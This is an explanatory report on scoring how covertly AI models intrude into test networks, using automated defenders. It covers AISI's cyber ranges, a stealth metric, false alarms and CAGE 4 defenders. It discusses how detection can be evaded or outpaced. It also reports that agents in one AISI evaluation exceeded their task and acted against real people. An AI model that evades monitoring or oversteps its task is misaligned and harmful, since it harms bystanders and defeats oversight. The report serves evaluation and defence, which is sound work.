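# Automated defenders as opponents in tests of how covertly AI systems intrude

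## What a defender agent adds to a test of AI intrusion

AI developers and government institutes test how well AI systems can break into computer networks. They want to know what a model could do for a criminal or a hostile state, and how fast that ability is growing. The simplest way to grade a test is by whether the AI system reached a set goal, such as obtaining an administrator's password.

Real intruders usually need to go unnoticed long enough to get what they came for. Covertness is how hard an attacker's activity is for competent defenders to notice. Some tests try to measure it by putting an automated defender into the network with the AI attacker and recording how long the attacker stays undetected, which gives a stealth score. This score depends on the defender as well as the attacker, which causes most of the difficulties in building or judging such a test.

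### The range and the parties in it

A cyber range is an isolated network, real or simulated, in which people can run and record attacks and defences. Much like an office network, it has workstations, servers, user accounts and a directory that controls who can log in where. Simpler tests use capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model exploits a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden "flag". The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities, uses both. Ranges exist to test whether a model can link many steps into one attack. Even expert-level capture-the-flag challenges test only specific skills in isolation, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, whereas real attacks chain dozens of steps across many machines.

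The isolation protects people outside the test. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a cyber evaluation in which AISI gave agents internet access. In a few runs, the agents went well beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, then tightened internet access and added real-time monitoring before resuming most of the work.

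Up to three parties act inside a range. The attacker under test is the AI system whose intrusion ability and covertness the evaluators want to measure. The defender watches for the attacker and may act against it. A defender agent is software that does this and decides by itself when to raise an alarm or respond. The third party is ordinary users and administrators, or scripts that imitate them, who log in, open files, mistype passwords and install updates. Range builders can easily leave out this benign activity, but doing so makes a test of covertness much worse. On a silent network any event is suspicious, so a defender could catch every attacker by raising an alarm at the first sign of activity.

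Human security testers already treat detection as part of the exercise. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) runs red-team assessments, in which its staff act as real attackers against an organisation that has requested the test. CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* describes an assessment of about three months that tested the organisation's detection and response. In the first phase, the team tried to avoid detection as well as gain access. Another CISA advisory on a red-team exercise also describes what both the red team and the network's defenders did. These assessments use an attack to measure a defence, whereas a covertness test for an AI attacker uses a defence to measure the attack, so its results mean little until someone has checked the defence.

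### The Last Ones and Zero Energy

AISI's cyber range "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that in later testing Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

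These figures measure only how far a model got. A model that completed 22 steps would get the same score whether its actions would have set off an alarm at every step or at none. AISI states that the range had no active defenders or defensive tooling, and that the model faced no penalty for actions that would trigger security alerts. It therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable networks once someone had given it access.

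To measure covertness, a test needs both a way to detect the attacker and a penalty for being detected. Running a detection system on the logs of old runs adds only detection. Because the model had no reason to be quiet in those runs, the number of alerts would show how noisy it is when noise carries no penalty. That could be far from how noisy it would be when an alarm can end the attack.

Another reason to add defenders, according to AISI, is that as models improve, ranges without defences no longer distinguish between the strongest ones. AISI said it would build ranges with active monitoring, endpoint detection and real-time incident response.

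"Zero Energy", on which AISI reported on 1 December 2026, includes some defences. It simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range*, the fullest press account, reports that AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps and that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber security authority, helped to review the design. The network has three separate domains of accounts and machines (corporate, management and research), a dedicated workstation for privileged administration, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and endpoint protection, which is software on each machine that blocks or flags suspected malicious activity. The models started with network access but no login credentials, and they had to recover the stored password hash of the research domain's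 built-in administrator account. AISI did not deliberately build in a route to that goal.

GPT-6.2 Astra did so in 12 of 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs that went to completion; an unrelated infrastructure problem cut the twelfth short, according to Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Since both Astra models always succeeded, the success rate no longer separates them, and only time and cost do. The median run took 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, against 42.6 hours and $429 for its predecessor. (The figure of "just over five hours" in some headlines belongs to the fastest run.)

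Several of AISI's caveats concern how hard the network was to break into. A router misconfiguration let the models reach internal services that were meant to be off limits. AISI had turned off several Windows protections, including one for stored credentials, because they did not work well with the range's virtual machines. The systems also lacked patches from September 2026 onwards. The models ran without their usual safeguards against misuse, so a member of the public might not be able to get the same help.

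The range also lacked several things that bear directly on covertness: a security operations centre (the team that watches a company's alerts), human or AI incident response, and real users. Its endpoint protection counts as a simple defender agent by the definition above, and could presumably block some of what the models tried. But nobody was there to read an alert and act on it, and AISI graded the runs on the hash alone.

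The NCSC made the same distinction. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, wrote a companion post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine quotes him as saying that the results do not "provide evidence that a model could evade a capable security operations team". According to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, Haigh also thinks that attacks of this kind would be detectable, which helps only if the defenders react in time. This is a plausible expert judgement, but Zero Energy did not measure detectability.

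AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling" in a blog post, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. That is a fair description of attacking skill, because bigger budgets, better supporting software or a human guide could all improve the results. But the findings are not a floor for success against a monitored network, because adding a competent security team to the same range, with nothing else changed, would most likely lower the success rate or leave it the same.

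For many organisations, the gap perhaps doesn't matter very much. Haigh considers it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own. A company with nobody watching its alerts resembles Zero Energy in that respect. The gap does matter to anyone who wants to know whether monitoring still works against these models. A model could also quite possibly become much better at reaching goals without becoming any harder to detect. Irregular, a company that evaluates the offensive skills of AI models, treats these abilities separately in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which lists evasion and network attack as separate domains.

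### From the attacker's action to the defender's response

Several steps connect an attacker's action to a defender's response, and each can fail. Suppose an attacker tries a list of common passwords against the accounts on a file server.

An action such as forty failed login attempts in a minute leaves a trace if the server is configured to record failed logins. The trace becomes telemetry, the logs and sensor records from which a defender must infer an attack, only if the server sends its records to wherever the defender looks. The defender then has to judge that forty failures from one workstation are more than a forgetful employee would produce, and raise an alarm. In response, a person or program locks the accounts, cuts the workstation off from the network, or starts investigating what else that workstation has done. If the response stops the attacker's progress, that is containment,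 although a well-divided network can also contain an attacker without any response.

A defender agent acts mainly at the last two links, alarm and response. The range's builder settles the earlier links by choosing what the machines record and what the defender receives. Some defenders can also act one link earlier, for instance by ordering a closer scan of a suspicious machine to get more telemetry. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* lists tasks that AISI and the NCSC have suggested for defensive AI. Some come before any attack, such as scanning systems for misconfigurations and vulnerabilities. Others belong to the alarm, such as sorting alerts and finding patterns across logs, or to the response, such as blocking traffic and quarantining suspicious processes.

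An attacker can finish a run unnoticed because its actions left no trace, because the range did not collect the trace, or because the defender had the record and overlooked it. Only the first is much of a credit to the attacker, and even that depends on what the machines were set to record. An attacker can also succeed because the defender notices it too late. Mathur quotes AISI's remark that a real attacker would have to "avoid or outpace" detection and any security team, which covers both stealth and speed. A slow defender makes a fast, noisy attacker look good. The Zero Energy run times do not show how much time a defender would have had, because that time starts at the first action visible in the telemetry, which may come minutes or many hours into a run.

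A detection event is an alarm or response that the evaluators can correctly tie to something the attacker did. An alarm set off by an employee who forgot a password doesn't count, even if the attacker is active elsewhere at the time, because the defender has learned nothing about the attack. Such alarms count toward the false-alarm rate, and they can do harm when the defender can respond as well as warn. Rik Ferguson of the security company Forescout warns in Professional Security's *Cyber Shield comments* that in hospitals, industrial plants and public services, the wrong defensive action can be as disruptive as the attack. A defender that isolates every machine at the first unusual login would reduce any stealth score to zero, but it would be too disruptive for a hospital to use.

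The evaluators' own monitoring is not part of this chain. In the Zero Energy runs, AISI watched the models separately to keep them within the limits of the test, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*. Such a monitor may have access to every command a model issues, which no company's security team could have, so its alarms should not count toward a stealth score.

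### Three kinds of defender agent

A rule-based defender raises an alarm when the telemetry meets a condition written in advance, such as more than ten failed logins in a minute or a file that matches known malware. It treats the same records the same way every time, which is useful for measurement, but it misses whatever the rule writers did not foresee. Some rules are more general than others. In one phase of its exercise, the CISA team set out to build the organisation's ability to detect attackers by their behaviour; matching known indicators would catch only attacks that someone had already catalogued.

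A trained policy is a program that learns to defend a network from many simulated attacks, usually by trial and error, with a reward for keeping the attacker from making progress. The CAGE challenges, a series of public contests in automated network defence, have produced such defenders. A trained policy can learn responses that nobody would have thought to write as rules, but what it learns may work only against the attackers it faced in training.

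A language model can also serve as the defender. It reads alerts and logs as text, reasons about them and chooses an action, which is closest to what a human analyst does. It may reach different conclusions from the same evidence on different runs. The NCSC already imagines "blue" agents that defend networks in real time, alongside "red" agents that look for weaknesses.

### One number, two causes

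Whichever kind of defender the evaluators choose, the score depends on the defender's skill as well as the attacker's. Suppose an attacker takes 20 actions that show up in the telemetry, and the defender has the same independent chance of noticing each one. For the same 20 actions, raising that chance from 1% to 10% reduces the attacker's probability of going entirely unnoticed from about 82% to about 12%.

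A quieter attacker, with only 5 visible actions, stays unnoticed by the better of these two defenders about 59% of the time. Someone who reads the two results in separate publications, 82% for the first attacker and 59% for the second, will conclude that the noisier one is more covert. Real detections are not independent, since a defender that has noticed one odd login will often look harder at the next, but the reversal requires only that the two defenders differ in strength.

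Running both attackers against the same defender corrects the order of these two, but it does not always rank attackers correctly. A defender trained against attackers that resemble one of the two may catch that one easily and miss the other, which then looks covert because it is unfamiliar to the defender. Simply picking the strongest defender available does not help either, because a defender that catches every attacker in the first minute gives them all the same score. Such a test separates attackers no better than a range with no defender.

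## Defining and computing a stealth score

Suppose an AI attacker spends four hours in a range and takes 600 actions. The defender raises an alarm after two hours, the attacker reaches its goal after three, and the defender raises a second alarm after three and a half. Both alarms are about things the attacker did. Evaluators could score this run in at least four ways.

Testers could score stealth by dividing alarms by actions, for example one alarm per 300 actions. But actions have no natural unit. A program that tries 10,000 passwords could count as one action or 10,000, and an attacker could lower its ratio by listing the same folder repeatedly, without triggering fewer alarms. The ratio also gives every alarm the same weight, although the first may be enough to end a real intrusion.

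The time to the first detection event, two hours in this run, is closer to what a security team cares about. But it is undefined for a run without any detection, and it doesn't measure how much the attacker accomplished before being detected. Two hours is enough for an attack that takes 20 minutes but not for one that takes a week.

Evaluators could also measure the share of runs in which the attacker is still undetected at the end. This is easy to do, but an attacker can get a perfect score by doing nothing, and the share can only fall as runs get longer.

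Evaluators could instead count how often the attacker reaches its goal before any detection event. An idle attacker then scores zero, and the count is close to what most real intruders need. But a quiet, incompetent attacker also scores zero. This count still seems the best main measure, provided evaluators publish enough other results to show why a score is low.

### The definition of S

Let S(a, d, b) be the probability that attacker a reaches its goal before a detection event by defender d, amid benign activity b. To make this exact, write G for the time at which the attacker reaches the goal, D for the time of the first detection event, and L for the time limit of a run. If the attacker never gets there, G is infinite, and if the defender never detects anything, D is infinite. Then

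S(a, d, b) = P(G < D and G ≤ L).

To estimate S, evaluators repeat the run with the same attacker, defender and benign activity, then divide the number of runs in which the attacker reached its goal before any alarm by the total number of runs. The run described above does not count toward the numerator, because the first alarm came an hour before the attacker reached its goal.

The letter a stands for a model together with its instructions, tools and budget, and in particular whether anyone told it to avoid detection. S also depends on the network, the goal and the time limit, which do not appear in the brackets, so evaluators have to hold them fixed and state them.

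S can never exceed the attacker's chance of reaching its goal. An attacker that reaches its goal in 90% of runs and goes unnoticed in half of those has an S of 45%, and so does one that reaches its goal in 50% of runs and goes unnoticed in 90% of those. If the defender only watches, publishing the goal rate next to S distinguishes the two attackers. The goal rate is less informative when the defender can respond, because the responses lower it too.

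The definition also ignores anything the defender finds after the attacker reaches its goal. Irregular's *Offensive Cyber Capabilities Analysis* defines operational security more broadly, as the skill of remaining hidden during an operation and afterwards, including from forensic investigators. Ignoring later detection is reasonable for an attacker that wants to copy one file, but a test of an attacker that wants to stay in a network for months needs a different goal, such as holding access for a set period.

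### Tying an alarm to the attacker

A defender that ignores the telemetry and raises alarms at random, once an hour on average, stays silent for t hours with probability e^(−t). If evaluators count any alarm as a detection, this defender "detects" a given attacker within six hours with probability 1 − e^(−6), about 99.8%, which would look like nearly perfect sensitivity.

The resulting stealth scores would be just as misleading, because they would depend only on the attacker's speed. An attacker that always reaches its goal in 20 minutes would get an S of about 72%, and one that always takes four hours would get about 2%, no matter how quiet either was.

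Requiring the defender to name a machine only partly prevents lucky detections. Suppose a defender raises random alarms at an average rate of one an hour, each naming one of 20 machines, and the attacker has been active on five of those machines from the start. If evaluators accept any alarm that names one of the five, about a quarter of the alarms will match by luck. The defender will then be credited with detecting the attacker within six hours with probability 1 − e^(−1.5), or about 78%. A stricter rule would require the alarm to identify the machine or account and the suspicious behaviour, and to come within a stated time after that behaviour. Evaluators can check their rule by matching alarms from a run with no attacker against the attacker's log from another run, since any matches must be due to luck.

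Old traces of intrusion cause a similar problem. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) set an attacker based on Claude Opus 4.6 against defender agents in 20 runs of about six hours, half on an enterprise range and half on a military one. Both ranges already contained malware and other traces of simulated earlier break-ins. Before the attacker arrived, the researchers gave the defender 30 minutes alone in the network to harden it, clean up and learn what was there. In one run the defender found and removed destructive malware that the range's builders had apparently planted. The removal was good security work but not a detection of the attacker under test.

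Balassone and colleagues had a language model draft a timeline of each run from both sides' logs, and a human supervisor checked it against the raw records. Their method counts an alert, a log entry or a response as a detection, but the caption to their results mentions only alerts and responses. The narrower rule is better because activity can be logged without any defender judging it suspicious.

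### False alarms and the ROC curve

Correct matching stops a defender from getting credit for luck, but a defender can still catch more attackers by raising more alarms. Most detection software has a threshold for raising an alarm. Suppose a defender gives every login session a suspicion score. Ordinary sessions average 0 and the attacker's sessions average 1.5, and both sets of scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The network has 200 ordinary sessions a day. The attacker always reaches its goal, which takes four sessions, and the defender judges each session independently.

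| Alarm threshold | Ordinary sessions flagged | False alarms | Attacker sessions flagged | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1% | about one every four days | 7% | 76% |
| 2 | 2.3% | about 5 a day | 31% | 23% |
| 1 | 16% | about 32 a day | 69% | 1% |

The attacker and the defender's ability to tell attackers from employees are the same in every row. Only the threshold changes, and S falls from 76% to 1%. An evaluator could therefore make a model look dangerous or harmless just by choosing the threshold.

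The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of attacker sessions that the defender flags against the share of ordinary sessions that it flags, at every possible threshold. A defender that guesses at random produces a straight diagonal, since it flags both kinds equally often. A better defender's curve bends towards the corner where it flags every attacker session and no ordinary ones. Changing the threshold only moves a defender along its curve, and it must get better at detection to reach a higher one.

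So S means little without a false-alarm rate. Evaluators can agree before the trial on a tolerable number of false alarms, perhaps five a day, and set each defender's threshold to meet it in runs that contain the benign activity but no attacker. They can also publish S at several thresholds. Either way, the amount of benign activity matters. With 2,000 ordinary sessions a day, the false-alarm rate in the middle row of the table would produce about 46 false alarms a day. Defenders with the same false-alarm rate can still differ in sensitivity, and correcting S for that is a separate step.

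One defender in the experiments by Balassone and colleagues noticed the attacker within 21 minutes but also caused five incidents by hardening systems too aggressively. Their table of detection times omits false alarms, so a reader can't tell whether the 21 minutes reflects good judgement or a low threshold.

### Censoring and competing outcomes

The same table shows how much the undetected runs matter. Thirteen of the 20 runs have a detection time, from 8 minutes to about two hours, with a median of 30 minutes. In four runs the defender never detected the attacker, though the accompanying text counts three. The last three have no usable time: in one an exploit crashed the range's console, in one the defender's session ended before the attacker broke through, and in one the attacker ran out of options. If all seven of these runs count as longer than the longest recorded time, the median rises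 to somewhere between 49 and 90 minutes. (The figures pool two networks and two defender models, so they show only how large the effect can be.)

Statisticians call a run censored when it ends before the defender detects the intrusion. The detection time is then unknown, but it is at least as long as the run. Survival analysis, a branch of statistics, makes use of this partial information. Medical researchers use it when patients leave a study while still alive.

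In survival analysis, the standard way to handle runs that end before detection is the Kaplan–Meier estimate. Suppose evaluators start ten runs and the defender detects the attacker in two of them during the first hour. After two hours, a power failure ends four of the remaining eight. In the third hour, the defender detects one of the four attackers still active. The estimated chance of staying undetected for three hours is 8/10, for the first hour, times 3/4, for the third hour among the runs still going, which gives 60%. Counting the interrupted runs as undetected would give 70%, and excluding them would give 50%.

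The estimate assumes that the interrupted runs would have gone on much like the others. This is plausible when the cause is a power failure, or an infrastructure problem like the one that cut short one of GPT-6 Astra's runs on Zero Energy. It is not plausible when the attacker gives up because it can't find a way forward, crashes the range with its own exploit, or is stopped by the network's design. These are competing outcomes, because once one of them has happened, the attacker will not reach its goal. Treating such a run as merely unfinished gives the attacker credit for a success it would not have had.

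When a run can end in several ways, the usual method is to estimate the probability that it has ended in each way by a given time. S is the probability that a run has ended as "goal first" by the time limit. If no outside failure interrupted any run, S is the number of "goal first" runs divided by the total number of runs, including those that were blocked, abandoned or crashed.

In one of the military runs by Balassone and colleagues, the attacker made more than 80,000 password guesses and the defender never noticed. The attacker took over no machines, because the network's internal divisions kept it out. This run counts as a success for the attacker when the measure is the share of runs undetected at the end, but it adds nothing to S. Readers can learn little about covertness from either figure, since almost any competent defender would notice 80,000 guesses.

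The researchers classified none of the ten military runs as a compromise, so S is zero for those runs whatever the defenders did. All ten enterprise runs were compromises, three of them without any detection, so the pooled S is at least 30%. Calculating it exactly would require the time of compromise in the other seven, which the table of detections doesn't give. Detection also did little to stop the attacker in the enterprise runs. The fastest detection came at 8 minutes, in a run where the attacker went on to take over all 12 machines. S correctly counts such a run as a failure of covertness, but a low S is not evidence that the network was safe.

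### Three measures on the same runs

The runs in the following table are invented. Two attackers, Fast and Slow, each make five attempts against the same defender, which only watches and keeps reading the telemetry until the six-hour limit.

| Invented run | Goal reached after | First detection event after | Remarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast 1 | 40 min | 55 min | |
| Fast 2 | 45 min | 60 min | |
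| Fast 3 | 50 min | 70 min | |
| Fast 4 | 50 min | 20 min | |
| Fast 5 | 60 min | 30 min | |
| Slow 1 | 300 min | none | |
| Slow 2 | never | none | gave up after 180 min |
| Slow 3 | never | none | network blocked it |
| Slow 4 | never | 25 min | |
| Slow 5 | 320 min | 35 min | |

Slow is far more covert than Fast when measured by the share of runs still undetected at the end, with 60% against 0%. The order reverses under S, because Fast reached its goal before detection in three of five runs (60%) and Slow in only one (20%). Fast also has the longer average time to first detection, at 47 minutes against 30, but this average covers only detected runs and so omits the three Slow runs in which the defender detected nothing.

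Sorting the runs by what happened first explains most of the disagreement. The defender detected each attacker before it reached the goal in two of five runs. The difference in S comes entirely from Slow 2 and Slow 3, in which the attacker neither reached the goal nor was detected. An evaluator who discarded those two runs as failed attempts would raise Slow's S from 20% to 33%. Publishing all three shares (goal first, detection first, neither) takes almost no extra work and lets readers see whether an attacker scored badly because the defender noticed it or because it got stuck.

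### Irregular's evasion result

The best-known published figures for evasion are average success rates over attempts, not values of S. Irregular gives GPT-6 Astra 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol 51% in the Evasion domain of its Atomic Challenges, a suite of small tasks that each have a single objective. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the Evasion tasks include avoiding detection by existing security and monitoring tools.

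In a 2025 description of the testing platform by Irregular, the model has to carry out a task within a limited number of interactions while avoiding monitoring such as endpoint detection and response software. It succeeds if a flag, a random string hidden in the environment, appears in its commands or in their output. Irregular's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 Cybersecurity Capabilities Evaluation* likewise makes finding a secret flag the goal of all its challenges.

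It is less clear whether any defender reacts, but probably none does so the way a security team would. According to the 2025 description, another domain, Network Attack Simulation, tests the ability to react to changing circumstances and Evasion tasks do not, which suggests that Evasion tasks use fixed monitoring tools. Endpoint software can block a process by itself, so some tasks may contain a simple rule-based defender. But Irregular's assessments of the two models do not describe a defender that investigates and responds, or explain how an alarm affects the grade. Nobody can convert 52% into a stealth score without details of the defender, its false-alarm rate and the benign activity.

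The figures still help compare models on the same tasks, although a one-point difference means nothing. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 56% in its own assessment and 51% in the later one, and Irregular doesn't explain the change in either. There were only 22 medium and hard Atomic tasks across all three domains, so the Evasion average probably comes from a handful of tasks. Evasion scores have changed little over several models. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* gave the older GPT-5.2-Codex 49% for evasion, 79% for network attack and 80% for vulnerability research, while GPT-6 Astra scored 100% for both network attack and vulnerability research. If the tasks stayed roughly the same, models have become much better at attacking but hardly any better at evading the tools in this suite.

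This might reflect the tests more than the models. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), which drew on the same company's task library, concluded that AI cyber assessments often overlook evasion and detection avoidance. A few small tasks against fixed tools can easily miss an improvement that would show in a long intrusion.

### Two alerting systems in AISI's cloud

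AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a case in which two defenders watched the same environment. Over two weeks, AISI staff used several models to look for weaknesses in a staging copy of the institute's research platform, which held no real data. In one part of the exercise, an autonomous agent started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach information that a researcher should not be able to read. It succeeded by chaining five steps, and one model found this route for under £150.

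The staging copy had the same detection systems as the real platform. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity as a security event. A more advanced system, which scans the cloud environment and runs a lightweight sensor on its machines, flagged some of the aggressive behaviour as anomalous. AISI's examples are repeated attempts to assume credentials and unexpected traffic from the staging environment.

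An evaluator with only the basic system would have concluded that the agent was undetectable, even though the advanced system detected some of its behaviour. This is good evidence that the choice of defender can decide the result, but it does not show that the advanced system has a better ROC curve. AISI gives no false-alarm rate for either product, and the advanced one might raise more alarms about everything. Unexpected traffic may also be easier to spot in a staging environment than on a platform full of working researchers. AISI does not say whether the alarms came before or after the agent reached other users' data, so S cannot be calculated for either system.

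## Using a trained defender from the CAGE challenges

Evaluators can download an already trained defender from the CAGE challenges, which have produced several with published scores. The best-scoring defender is not necessarily the hardest to evade, because a CAGE score depends on much besides noticing intruders. The simulator used for scoring also randomly determines much of what a defender can notice.

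### CybORG and the four challenges

CAGE stands for Cyber Autonomy Gym for Experimentation. In machine learning, a gym is a simulated environment in which a program can act, observe the result and collect a reward, thousands of times. The challenges are organised by The Technical Cooperation Program (TTCP), a collaboration between Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US. All four run on a simulator called the Cyber Operations Research Gym, or CybORG. When an attacker "exploits" a server in a CAGE challenge, CybORG changes an entry in its description of the network, without running any malicious code.

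The first two CAGE challenges, from 2021 and 2022, have one defender protecting a small company network. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (2023) explains that the third has several defenders protecting a network of drones. *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents* (2023) describes the CAGE 2 network, which has five user machines, three enterprise servers, and an operational server with three other hosts.

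The attackers in the CAGE challenges are scripts. *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (King, Bowman and Huang, 2025) describes two from CAGE 2. B-line is programmed with the fastest route to the operational server and follows it with little variation. Meander is slower and works through each subnet before moving on to the next. Defenders start at zero and can only lose points. The organisers ran each defender against three attackers at game lengths of 30, 50 and 100 turns and added up all the losses, according to *Beyond CAGE* (2022). The top two entries lost about 55 and 57 points in total.

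CAGE 4, from 2024, is much larger. TTCP's *CAGE Challenge 4*, the official rules, describes a military base with a contractor's network attached. Five defender agents cover seven security zones. Nobody defends the contractor's network, where the attacker always keeps a foothold. Each zone has 4 to 16 machines, with the number chosen at random. An episode lasts 500 turns and has three mission phases, which change the penalty for a disruption in each zone. Simulated users work on the machines, sometimes set off false alerts, and sometimes let the attacker in by opening a phishing email.

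| Defender's action | Turns | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | 1 | Collects flagged activity; happens by default |
| Analyse | 2 | Looks for malware on one machine |
| Deploy decoy | 2 | Sets up a fake service that no ordinary user touches |
| Remove | 3 | Tries to stop processes already identified as malicious |
| Restore | 5 | Returns a machine to a known good state, with its services down meanwhile |
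| Block or allow traffic | 1 | Closes or opens a connection between zones |

### One turn of CAGE 4

Suppose the attacker holds a machine in the contractor's network during the first mission phase. It runs "aggressive service discovery" against a server in Restricted Zone A, which means connecting to the server to learn what services it offers. The simulator has a 75% chance of flagging the connection as malicious. In the same turn, users do local work or contact services, and each of these actions has a 1% chance of triggering a false alert.

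The zone's defender then receives its observation, which in the documented format is a list of 92 numbers. They give the mission phase, the state of the firewalls, short messages from the other defenders, and two yes-or-no entries for each machine, one for a malicious process and one for a malicious connection. A flagged scan and a false alert about a user's connection both appear as a 1 in a connection entry. *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Network Defense* (Singh, Rathbun and colleagues, 2024) points out that the simulator doesn't keep old alerts, so a defender has to store any it will use later.

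The defender then chooses an action. Analysing the server takes two turns and an exploit takes four, so an analysis that starts right after the scan may finish before there is any malware to find. Restoring the server takes five turns and would remove an intruder, but users can't reach its services in the meantime.

When the simulator then calculates the penalties, the defenders neither lose points for the scan nor gain any for noticing it. In this zone and phase, they lose 3 points when a user fails to reach a service, but only 1 point when a user accesses a compromised service or the attacker carries out its disruptive "Impact" action. A defender that correctly identifies a compromised server may therefore lose fewer points, at least in the short run, by leaving it alone. In the second phase, the defenders lose 10 points when a user fails to do local work in Operational Zone A, so a mistaken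 Restore there could lose them up to 50 points over its five turns.

These penalties determine how much suspicion a well-trained defender needs before it acts. That amount can differ between zones and phases, and a CAGE defender has no alarm threshold that an evaluator could set.

Some penalties don't depend on the defenders' skill. Singh and colleagues estimate that the attacker scores about 60 points on average in the contractor's network, where no defender can act.

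### Stealth as a menu choice

CAGE 4 attackers can also choose "stealth service discovery". It takes three turns instead of one, and the simulator has a 25% chance of flagging it instead of 75%. The official CAGE Challenge tutorial, *Service Discovery*, runs both versions on the same machine and gets the same list of services.

Both chances are fixed parameters, so an attacker needs no skill to be stealthy and only has to choose the stealthy version of the scan. An attacker that scans five machines has about a 0.1% chance of causing no flags if it always picks the aggressive version, and about 24% if it always picks the stealthy one. A one-line script can reach 24% as easily as an expert can. Picking the option labeled "stealth" shows that a language model understands the word, but not that it could make a real scan look like ordinary traffic.

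The standard scripted attacker picks the two kinds of scan equally often. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (Rice, Park and Kwasinski, 2026), a November 2026 audit of the benchmark, lists the probabilities with which the attacker chooses its next move.

TTCP's table of actions lists no chance of an alert for exploiting a service, gaining higher privileges or carrying out an Impact. If the table is complete, an attacker could take over a server and disrupt it without any alert, unless it touched a decoy. The table may be incomplete, because the observation has a separate entry for malicious processes, and something must trigger it. Before scoring stealth in CAGE 4, evaluators should run each attacker action a few hundred times and count the alerts.

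False alerts are common by comparison. The seven defended zones average ten machines each, or about 70 in total. If a user on every machine acted every turn, the 1% chance would produce about 350 false alerts in an episode. The true number is lower because users are sometimes idle, but a defender that reacted to every alert would still spend much of its time on uncompromised machines.

### How KEEP and H-MARL Expert learned to defend

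Reinforcement learning trains a defender by trial and error. The defender's policy is a function that turns an observation into a probability for each possible action. At first the probabilities are arbitrary. The training program runs some episodes and compares the rewards that followed each action with the rewards that a second network, the critic, predicted for that situation. It then raises the probability of the actions that led to higher rewards than predicted and lowers the probability of the others.

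Both of the defenders that researchers now use as reference points learned with a version of this called proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how much the policy can change at once. Let r be an action's new probability divided by its old one, and let A be how much better than expected the action turned out. For each action, PPO maximises

min(r·A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A),

where "clip" keeps r between the two limits. With ε at 0.2, a Restore that had a probability of 10% and turned out well gains nothing from going above 12% in one update. The reward is the only guide in this procedure. A policy learns to notice attackers only as far as noticing them saves points.

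King and colleagues at the security company Cybermonic and George Washington University developed KEEP, which represents the network as a graph, with machines as nodes and their connections as edges. KEEP adds information from each machine's neighbours, and then from their neighbours, to the machine's description before scoring every possible action on that machine. It applies the same calculation to each node, so it can handle a network of any size, which it needs to do in CAGE 4. Its five agents trained separately. One learned to analyse machines often, while the other four concentrated on enforcing firewall rules. Firewall rules can stop an undetected attacker, so some of KEEP's success comes from containment rather than detection.

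H-MARL, by Singh and colleagues, uses a master policy to pick a type of task, such as investigating or recovering machines, and a sub-policy for that task to pick the particular action. The researchers first trained the sub-policies while hand-written expert rules chose the type of task. They then froze the sub-policies and trained a master policy to replace the rules. H-MARL Expert apparently keeps the rules, since the audit describes the other version, H-MARL Meta, as the one with the learned master. The published scores are −129.53 for Expert and −181.62 for Meta, so the rules did better than the learned master.

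Rule-based entries also did well in the contest. KEEP finished fifth of 14 entries with −193.68, and King and colleagues say it was the best entry not based on heuristics. The winner scored −113.81 and the runner-up −118.46. None of the four teams ahead of KEEP released code or trained weights, and H-MARL Expert appeared only after the contest. KEEP and H-MARL Expert became the reference defenders because other people can run them, which is a good practical reason to use them but little evidence of their strength.

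### What the audit found in the scores

Rice and colleagues ran the two released defenders on 100 episodes each, using the same 100 random seeds for the network to compare the defenders episode by episode. They recorded every action the simulator carried out and, for KEEP, which machines the attacker actually controlled. In separate checks with several random seeds, KEEP averaged −191.34 and H-MARL Expert −131.34, close to the published scores. The published scores are therefore accurate, and the audit's criticisms concern how to interpret them.

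On the paired episodes, KEEP scored −187.32 and H-MARL Expert scored −136.43. The simulator deducts one point for every Restore a defender orders, a penalty that the official reward tables don't list. KEEP orders about 77 Restores per episode, which account for 41.4% of its loss, while H-MARL Expert orders about 37, which account for 27.3%. The penalty makes up 40 of the 51 points between the two defenders, so most of the gap comes from KEEP restoring machines more often, not from the difference in defensive skill that someone reading the leaderboard would assume.

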